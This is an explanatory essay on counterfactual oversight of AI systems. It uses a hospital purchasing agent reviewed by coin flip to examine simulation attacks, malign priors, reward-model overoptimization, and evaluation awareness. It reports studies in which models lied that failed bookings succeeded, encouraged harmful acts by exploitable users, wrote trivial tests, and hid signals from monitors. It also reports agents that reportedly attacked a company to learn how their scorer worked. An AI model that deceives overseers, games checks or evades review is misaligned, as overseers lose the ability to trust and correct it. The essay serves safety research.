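If he is right, a strong predictor already had concepts of Bob, training and oversight, and the reviews only made its estimates more accurate. So accepting the suggestion means conceding that, for strong predictors, the design contained a hypothetical overseer all along. It requires no such concession for a weak predictor that knows nothing about Hugh except his ratings. Bob is also a mild idealization, an ordinary man who has taken a training course. If 50 other people have taken the same course, their ratings are good evidence about his, whereas nobody has completed the open-ended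 reflection that V might require.

Without a real Bob, though, nobody can settle a disagreement about how he would rate an order. Two predictors might match all of Hugh's past ratings, yet one predicts that Bob would give the new masks 0.8 and the other predicts 0.3. A single real review by Bob would show which was closer. The hospitals would do better to train Bob while Hugh is still there and have both men rate the same 200 orders, so they know how much the two men's ratings differ before they need a replacement.

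### Rating tomorrow's decisions today

In Christiano's scheme for synthesizing training data, the overseer judges situations before they arise. Each morning, the overseer labels some observations, and a system called the actor trains on the labels to predict which action the overseer would recommend. The actor then makes decisions by itself for the rest of the day.

In the simplest version, the overseer spends the morning labelling observations from earlier days, each tagged with today's date. New observations during the day get the same tag, so the actor predicts what the overseer would have said about each one if it had occurred earlier and he had labelled it that morning.

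The actor has never trained on observations that really come from today. Christiano imagines a picture tagged "November 29" in which the sun's position shows that it is November 30. The actor might predict how the overseer would label the picture on December 1, or how he would have labelled it on November 29 if he had somehow received a picture from the next day. It might also decide that it is confused about the weather. Christiano isn't sure what the actor should do. The date stands in for more important changes, especially those that come from using increasingly sophisticated AI systems.

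He tries to solve this by adding more learning systems:

1. A distinguisher estimates whether an observation comes from the morning's training or from real use. If it is more than 99% sure of real use, the system stops and alerts the user. The actor trains on data that is a day old, so that it doesn't notice differences the distinguisher misses. Used alone, this check would reject far too much, including any observation that contains a calendar.
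2. A synthesizer invents observations for the coming day and scores well if the distinguisher mistakes them for real use. The overseer labels them in the morning, and the actor trains on them.
3. A censor hides details that the synthesizer could not have invented. Christiano's example is a daily message from the pope with a cryptographic signature. The synthesizer can adapt yesterday's message but can't forge today's signature, so the system blanks out the signature in both the invented message and the real one. The censor has to hide enough for the distinguisher to see at least a 1% chance that the message came from training, and should hide as little as possible beyond that.
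4. An evaluator learns which of two censored versions the overseer finds more useful. The censor can then do more than blank out details, for example by replacing a long passage with a summary.

The 1% rule gives a weaker guarantee than random sampling does. If the distinguisher weights both kinds of data equally and its probabilities are accurate, any observation that passes is at most 99 times as common in real use as in training. An actor that errs on one in 100,000 training observations would then err on at most about one in 1,000 observations in real use. With a coin flip, the two error rates would be equal on average.

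Christiano writes that the scheme "is not very good", and he calls the most general form of censoring completely outlandish given existing learning techniques. But he takes it as evidence that losing the overseer is a practical problem, and that no theoretical result makes it unsolvable. This depends on whether the synthesizer can anticipate the next day. If it can't, the censor may have to hide information that the actor needs.

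Even if the synthesizer succeeds, Hugh's labels only cover situations like today's. If he died tonight, the actor would have no labels for next year's situations unless the synthesizer had already invented them. But the scheme does have Hugh judge invented orders, rather than relying on a guess at how he would judge a real one, so he can still prove the predictor wrong. For example, while he still has his job, he can rate dozens of invented contracts like the one that abolishes his post. Christiano suggests rewarding the synthesizer for producing realistic cases that the actor handles badly.

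*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the research organization LawZero, describes a more recent design that does not need continuing reviews. Its predictor estimates the probability that statements in natural language are true. Training never uses feedback from the predictor's outputs in deployment, so that it is not rewarded for the effects of its predictions. Hugh's death would not interrupt this training. But "Hugh would have approved of this order" would then be a statement about an event that never happened, and no sampled review could test the predictor's estimate.

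### When false reviews outnumber real ones

Reviews can also be so rare that they might as well be impossible. Suppose a software fault makes the log show a review that never happened once in every million decisions. If f is the fault rate and ε the review probability, the share of apparent reviews that are false is about

f / (f + ε).

| Review probability | Real reviews per billion decisions | False entries per billion decisions | Share of apparent reviews that are false |
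|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

In the last row, the purchasing agent would come across a false entry about every ten months and a real review about once every 830 years.

Suppose the false entries always give the cheap gloves 1 and the usual gloves 0, while Hugh would give them 0.2 and 0.8. When ε is 1 in 100,000, an agent that predicts the rating given that the log shows a review expects about 0.27 for the cheap gloves and 0.73 for the usual ones. When ε is 1 in a million, it expects 0.6 and 0.4, so it buys the cheap gloves. The agent predicts the log correctly in both cases, but its choice switches once more than 37.5% of apparent reviews are false.

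The agent should therefore condition on the coin coming up heads, not on a review appearing in the log. If the fault is independent of the coin, it affects only one in a million of the decisions that come up heads, however small ε is. To train such an agent, the designers need a separate record of the coin flips so that they can discard log entries that don't match it. That record can also have faults, so they should keep ε well above the rate of anything that could be mistaken for a review. The agent also has to distinguish the coin and Hugh's answer from the records of them, just as it had to distinguish his judgment from the recorded rating.

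Hugh's death is the limiting case because the chance of a real review by him is zero. Any rating that arrives under his name after March comes from a fault or a forgery, so an agent that conditions on receiving one would be predicting only faulty or forged ratings.

### Reviews inside a simulation

Someone might also produce false reviews on purpose. Christiano describes such an attack, which he warns is weird, in Arbital's *Of simulations and inductive definitions*. An AI system, A, does each task as it predicts its user would, and 1% of the time the user does the task instead. A then receives a message urging it to run a program, P, which would create N copies of A in its exact current state. Whenever a copy tried to consult the user, another program would answer instead, and its answer to this message would be to run P. According to the message, there is also a small chance, c, that a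 similar attack is already running on A's computer.

The real user would delete the message. But A can't tell whether it is the original or a copy, and in the copies the "user" runs P. If A runs P with probability p, the chance that copies exist is

q = c + p − cp.

One way of counting compares the expected number of copies, qN, with the single original. A then has a qN/(qN + 1) chance of being a copy, and it runs P with that probability. Suppose c is one in a million and N is 10 million. Even if A never intended to run P, it would expect 10 copies for each original and put its chance of being a copy at 10/11. That gives it a reason to run P, which makes copies more likely, and p ends up extremely close to 1. On another way of counting, A is a copy with probability N/(N + 1) if copies exist, so p = qN/(N + 1), or about 91%. A system that ignores the possibility of simulations deletes the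 message.

Rare reviews could make the attack easier. Suppose an agent estimates who will rate its decision, given that a review takes place, and the attacker simulates a copy of the agent that is always reviewed. At a review probability of 1 in 100,000, one such copy with a one-in-a-million chance of existing has the same effect as the log fault and accounts for 9% of the reviews the agent expects. A hundred copies would account for 91%. Conditioning on the coin doesn't help, because the simulation has its own coin and the agent can't tell it from the real one.

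Christiano considers several defenses. Designers could train A on many machines and keep only the copy on one "real" computer, so that A learns to expect that it is on that computer. But an attacker might simulate the whole training process. Designers could also define the user's judgment by an explicit program, such as a brain emulation. But if the emulation took too much computation to run often, A would have to understand its code well enough to rule out tampering.

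Sharing data among systems looks more practical. If a million systems received the message at once and each had a 1% chance of a review, about 10,000 would get a human answer, and the others could learn from those answers. At 0.001%, about 10 would get one. Potentially catastrophic actions would have to be slow enough for the corrections to arrive first. A watchdog could also call a human whenever it estimated more than a 0.0001% chance that the user would judge an action a critical failure. It could then still call one when almost certain that it was in a simulation, as long as it left about a one-in-a-million chance that it wasn't.

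Christiano prefers to influence how the system reasons. A person who reads the message does not wonder whether the reviewer is simulated, and an AI could understand that copies of it might exist and still behave the same way. He offers no way to guarantee such reasoning, and *Concrete approval-directed agents* still lists simulations as an open concern. He doubts that the problem will be central to AI control, partly because it should show up in fairly weak systems long before it could cause a catastrophe.

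### A hostile controller on the real Earth

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai raises two related worries about counterfactual oracles. In the first, "benign induction", an oracle may come to believe, perhaps correctly in some sense, that it is in a simulation whose operators will change its training signal at a chosen moment. In the second, "reward takeover", the oracle predicts that a hostile agent on the real Earth, such as an unaligned AI or an unfriendly government, will control its future reward, so it already gives answers that benefit that agent.

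The purchasing agent could face the same problem if a hostile company might buy the hospitals and rate the cheap gloves 1 and the usual gloves 0. The agent would switch to the cheap gloves if it saw more than a 37.5% chance that the company would enter the rating instead of Hugh. That is unlikely if Hugh answers within a week, but more plausible if he waits years to see how an order turns out, because the wait gives someone else more time to take over. The hospitals could set a deadline after which unanswered reviews lapse, though Hugh would then have to judge without the later results.

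### Does a good predictor have to believe in simulators?

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* examines a case much like that of Hugh after long thought. People use a predictor to forecast what someone in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. Distant aliens could guess what the predictor has observed and build many copies of it that then observe a message the aliens chose. If the predictor could detect simulations, the aliens could instead use real planets as "zoos" and influence the person in the room with tiny robots. A predictor that can't tell which room it is predicting would then mostly predict the aliens' message.

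Ordinary reviews would do little to rule this out. As a commenter on the essay explains, each observation of the person counts against the aliens' hypothesis only if that hypothesis predicted something different. The aliens would therefore make their copies match reality until an important decision, so a thousand accurate ratings of glove orders would fit both hypotheses equally well.

One proposal is to give more weight to copies of the predictor whose decisions have more influence. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, gives the example of an oracle that predicts whether a president will approve of a decision ten years later. The oracle expects simulators to reward one answer, and there may be far more simulated oracles than real ones. Matolcsi replies that people should care about probabilities weighted by what is at stake. If there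 are 1,000 simulations for every real decision, but the real one matters a million times as much as each simulated one, the real one gets 99.9% of the weight. The weakness of this proposal is that someone has to tell the predictor what matters. *Some problems with making induction benign* is pessimistic about getting such a measure right, because aliens could exploit any mistake in it.

The other answer is to penalize hypotheses that take a lot of computation, since modelling a person in a room should not require modelling an alien civilization. But a predictor might reason about the aliens abstractly, which takes far less computation than simulating them.

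Much of the later debate concerns the Solomonoff prior, an idealized rule that considers every program that could have produced the observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists ten posts about it from 2018 to 2025. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) explains why he stopped dismissing the worry. Because the Solomonoff prior does not assume that the predictor is itself a machine in the world, it needs extra information to specify that the observations come from a decision-maker's sensors and not, say, from the inside of a star. A universe whose inhabitants simulate only decision-makers already supplies most of that information, so the simulation hypothesis is relatively simple.

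Wyeth also lists many conditions the simulators would have to meet. Their universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, and its inhabitants must have enormous computing power and care about influencing other universes. Their hypothesis loses probability as time passes without an intervention. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign "in practice".

*Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024) raises a further doubt, since the attack works only if using the prior takes more power than understanding it well enough to control its predictions. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms that solve the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. That makes the attack conceivable, but it doesn't show that anyone would carry it out or that it would work on a trained neural network. Matolcsi himself expects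 the argument to have little practical importance for some time, and gives more ordinary reasons why it is dangerous to base decisions on an oracle's predictions.

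## How well do learned predictions of human ratings hold up in practice?

Of the methods in regular use, reinforcement learning from human feedback is the closest to counterfactual oversight. Wen and colleagues were studying this method when their models learned to mislead evaluators. Developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of a sample of an AI's outputs, then train the AI to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model stands in for human reviewers, as the predictor does in counterfactual oversight, and for the same reason. Training samples so many responses that collecting human feedback in real time would cost too much, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

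The two methods still differ in important ways:

| | Counterfactual oversight | Usual training with a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| When do people judge? | As long as the system runs | Often only before release |
| How long can a judgment take? | Hours or days | Usually seconds or minutes |
| How does a case reach a reviewer? | By a coin flip after the decision | Developers collect a batch of outputs |
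| When does the prediction matter? | At every decision | During training, when it shapes the AI's habits |

Experiments on reward models therefore can't show whether the strict design works, but they do test some of its premises, such as the claims that a small sample of judgments is enough and that an agent can safely act on predicted ratings.

### Feedback on less than 1% of behavior

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them the score. People watched two clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The predictor gave the clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, and put the probability that a person would choose the first at

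e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

If the first clip's predicted score is 1 higher than the second's, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is 73%. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the chance to 71%. While the agent practiced, people judged its newer clips and the predictor learned from their answers.

People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions and answered the average question in three to five seconds. On eight robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, with mixed results, and one agent never got past the first level of Q*bert. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no hand-written reward function, from 900 comparisons in under an hour. A few reviews can evidently guide a lot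 of behavior, at least when the overseer can recognize success quickly.

The timing of the feedback mattered too. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so its rallies never ended. The predictor had learned only part of the true reward from early play, and the agent maximized that part. This is good evidence that reviews should continue as the system changes.

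The system in this experiment chose which pairs people would judge, rather than sampling them at random. It used three predictors to guess the answers for ten times as many pairs as people would judge, then selected the pairs on which the guesses differed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random, so choosing Hugh's reviews by coin flip may be less of a disadvantage than the case for active learning suggests.

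The rate of questions also halved each time the number of training steps doubled. On that schedule, the purchasing agent would get as many reviews between its tenth and twentieth months as between its first and second. This suits Pong, whose rules never change, but the hospitals could be slow to notice a new kind of supplier.

### When predicted ratings rise and real ones fall

Turner objected that an agent searching for highly rated plans will find the ones its grader overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect, which they call overoptimization, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed to be able to collect any number of ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons. They then optimized language models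 against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the large one.

One of their methods, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. The purchasing agent does much the same when it picks the order with the highest predicted rating. The researchers measured how far this selection moves the model from its usual answers by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, K, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d = √K, the judge's real score followed

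R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the predictor. The real score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and is back where it started at twice that distance, while the predicted score keeps rising. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The best choice is then to search about 150 answers, for a gain of 1. Searching 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, would give a gain of only 0.66. They had settled on the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for the larger ones.

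Part of the gap between predicted and real scores comes from noise. If the predictor's errors vary as much as real quality does, answers with high predicted scores will, on average, exceed the average by only half as much as predicted. But simple noise like this can't make quality fall, because answers with higher predictions are still better on average. Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because the search reaches answers unlike any the predictor trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training sample, the predictor may keep favoring length well after it stops helping.

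They also found, less intuitively, that penalizing a model for moving away from its original behavior worked no better than stopping the training early, and that a larger language model did not overoptimize more than a smaller one. The second result is mildly reassuring about more capable agents, but the comparison covered only two sizes, and neither model could actively manipulate its judge.

Random reviews would help the hospitals notice overoptimization, because Hugh would be rating orders that the agent's search had already selected. Suppose the predictor expects his ratings to average 0.9, the true average is 0.8, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3. About 36 reviews would reduce the standard error to 0.05, which would make the gap fairly clear. Collecting them would take 11 days at a review probability of 0.1%, but three years at 0.001%.

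The experiment measures only how well the agent does by its judge's standards. Gao and colleagues point out that the judge's ratings can also differ from what people really want, and give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. In the terms used for Hugh, they measured the harm from predicting R(a) badly, but not the harm from using R(a) in place of V(a).

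### How much searching the reviews can support

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano expected a sophisticated learner, which also learns from unlabelled data, to need about as much data in total as one that uses no labels. A shortage of labels would then not rule out the approach. However, the reward models that Gao and colleagues trained did little better than guessing with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. If each of Hugh's reviews supplied one comparison, collecting 2,000 would take 20 months at a review probability of 0.1%. Larger reward models did not need many fewer comparisons to pass this threshold, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result contradicts some of their other findings and may be specific to their setup.

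Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons says something about at most 2M answers, of which only a share p is relevant to the question at hand. The agent can do no better than pick the best of those, so its average gain is at most

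σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

If p is 1%, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the ceiling on the gain only from about 2.5σ to about 4.5σ. With 1,000 comparisons, searching more than about 56 options does not raise the ceiling further and risks overoptimization.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest real score that best-of-n sampling reached with each predictor. For the smallest type of predictor, a curve proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. The pattern held even when noise reversed about a third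 of the judge's answers.

These results favor rare reviews in one respect, since the first few thousand comparisons provide most of the benefit. They also suggest that designers should limit how widely the agent searches based on how often Hugh has rated its choices. But the researchers found each peak by consulting the judge, which the hospitals could do only through more reviews. The researchers also have not tested the rule with human raters.

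### Keeping the predictor up to date

Collecting fresh feedback during training is the usual remedy for overoptimization, and Gao and colleagues calculated, but did not test, how much it should help. With reinforcement learning, the model's real score from their judge followed d(α − β log d), where d is the model's distance from its starting point. If developers retrain the predictor k times at equal distances, the formula adds βd log k to the final score, so going from 10 rounds to 100 helps as much as going from one to 10. Retraining does not reduce the errors due to noise. Gao and colleagues expect the calculation to fail when the rounds become very short, which most resembles continuous review.

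*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) still reports that training against a reward model eventually leads to overoptimization. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) attributes this to the reward model staying fixed while the AI's behavior changes, and proposes feeding the AI's internal states into the reward model at each round. This takes less effort than asking people again, but it adds no new human judgments. If the agent starts placing a kind of order that Hugh has never seen, its internal states may show that the order is unusual, but not what he would think of it.

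The training procedure in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) is closer to sampled review, because the feedback covers a random sample of the current AI's responses. For each of 64 prompts in a batch, the AI writes sixteen responses, and the system picks two at random for comparison. It updates the reward model with the result and then updates the AI. This outperformed both training on feedback collected in advance and the researchers' attempts to do without a reward model. However, earlier algorithms that used fresh feedback collapsed after some number of batches. The new one depends on an adjustment called an "affirmative nudge" to avoid this, so fresh samples alone were evidently not enough. The feedback also came from a simulator, which judged one in eight responses, 125 times the 0.1% that Hugh reviews.

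*Position* (2026) argues that agents should keep learning after release, using whatever reward they receive in use. It claims that if people decide when to update them, agents will indefinitely keep performing worse than they could. Christiano also wants learning to continue, but the paper's argument doesn't settle who should supply the reward. Reward is usually easiest to collect from the system's users, who can be easy to mislead.

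### Singling out the easiest users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Admitting the error tended to get a thumbs-down, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

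In another experiment, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful things they wanted to do. Most rated sensible advice highly, but a few "gameable" users rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged their drug use or violence, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A random sample would have found this behavior easily. If the model gives harmful advice to 2% of users, 1,000 sampled conversations contain about 20 examples, though 10 conversations have an 82% chance of containing none. But if users rate their own conversations, they could give all 20 a thumbs-up. So the rater should be someone the model had no opportunity to win over.

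Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are harder to target, because a model generally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it. Hugh lacks this protection because the purchasing agent learns from his emails so that it can predict his judgments with few reviews. It could also learn from those emails which arguments he finds hard to resist. If 1,000 hospital chains pooled their reviews, copies of the agent might also learn which overseers accept flimsy explanations. After the agent has acted, the chains could send each selected order to an overseer chosen at random from the whole group. This would make targeting harder, but the predictor would have to account for the overseers' different standards.

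The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked poorly. Adding safety examples made little difference to the therapist model, even when they made up as much as 75% of its training data. Using another model to screen out harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, however, this screening only taught the model to talk users out of booking, which is subtler than lying about the result.

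Their study is also relevant to Christiano's suggestion that Hugh approve the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. When the researchers had the therapist model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, although training had not included any written reasoning. An overseer who skimmed those reasons might well approve them. Williams and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

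### Judging a plan before seeing how it turns out

*MONA* concerns tricks that need more than one step. Suppose the purchasing agent first drafts the hospitals' criteria for judging suppliers, then chooses one. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it gets credit in the first step for whatever makes the second easier, so it may learn to draft criteria that any supplier would meet. MONA instead trains the agent to choose each action to maximize only the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

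Experiments with MONA used versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one task, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and it was rewarded when the program passed the tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote correct but trivial tests, so it earned a high measured reward for bad programs. Training with MONA led to a lower measured reward but better programs.

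In a second task, the model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical ones, and scored higher than is possible without knowing nationality. MONA scored about as high as the permitted information allows.

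The hidden signal came back when the researchers made approval depend on outcomes. They let a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The model learned to influence the copy through the tone of its writing. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens afterwards.

This counts against a supposed advantage of the coin procedure, which is that Hugh can take days to rate an order the agent has already placed. If he waits for the delivery, he also rewards anything the agent did to make the delivery look good. The hospitals could have him rate the order on what was known when the agent placed it, but he would then lose the benefit of hindsight.

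MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognizes the expected tests and returns the expected answers. The model also has an incentive to make the overseer think an action is better than it is. The researchers don't recommend MONA for present systems, for which they would improve monitoring first. They also accept that MONA would probably miss brilliant plans that no human overseer could appreciate in advance.

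### Can the AI tell when someone is judging it?

Evaluation awareness, an AI's ability to tell a test from real use, can make a staged test misleading. Suppose the purchasing agent splits 2% of its real orders to stay under the spending limit, and the designers test it on 1,000 invented orders. If the agent recognizes 90% of them as invented and behaves properly on those, the designers see about two split orders instead of 20 and conclude that the rate is 0.2%.

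Flipping a coin after the action to decide whether to review it prevents this, however good the agent is at spotting tests, because the order and its paperwork can't yet contain a clue. A sample of 1,000 reviews would then include about 20 split orders. Choosing at random beforehand is less safe, because a review form already attached to the file, or even an unusual delay, might reveal the choice.

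A test can also miss bad behavior even when the AI doesn't recognize that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for flattery and toxic language on the therapist model trained with 2% gameable users, it scored about the same as before training. The tests did not include the kind of user it had learned to exploit. Conversations sampled from real use would include such users as often as the model meets them.

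Designers sometimes have to judge an agent before it is in real use. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) considers auditors who must do this from old operational logs, which may contain few examples of situations the new agent often enters. Its method lets them add a limited number of test runs, chosen to fill those gaps. This makes better use of a few runs than random sampling might, but the runs are staged, so an agent could in principle behave differently in them than in real use.

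*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes an audit system for long-lived personal assistants that works more like Hugh's coin. After the agent finishes a task, the system checks its work with some probability. The system also randomizes which claims it checks, on the grounds that a predictable audit is no better than none against an agent that games it. From the available kinds of check, it picks the combination within its budget that is most likely to catch a fault. For example, two independent checks that catch 50% and 40% of faults would together catch 70%.

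On longer tasks, flipping a coin after each step can still let the agent learn of a review before the task is over. If Hugh calls a supplier about the first order in a series, the agent may hear of the call and behave better than usual for the rest. The hospitals can avoid this by waiting to flip the coin until the series is complete, but they will then find any problem later.

Random sampling also hides only which decisions people will judge, not how they will judge them. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face apparently to understand how their test's scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

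Finally, an unpredictable review may not deter an agent that has learned aims of its own. If the agent weighs its gain from a bad order against the expected penalty, a 0.1% chance of review deters it only when the penalty is more than 1,000 times the gain. An agent that follows Christiano's design doesn't weigh the two, because it acts on the rating it expects if the coin comes up heads, however unlikely that is.
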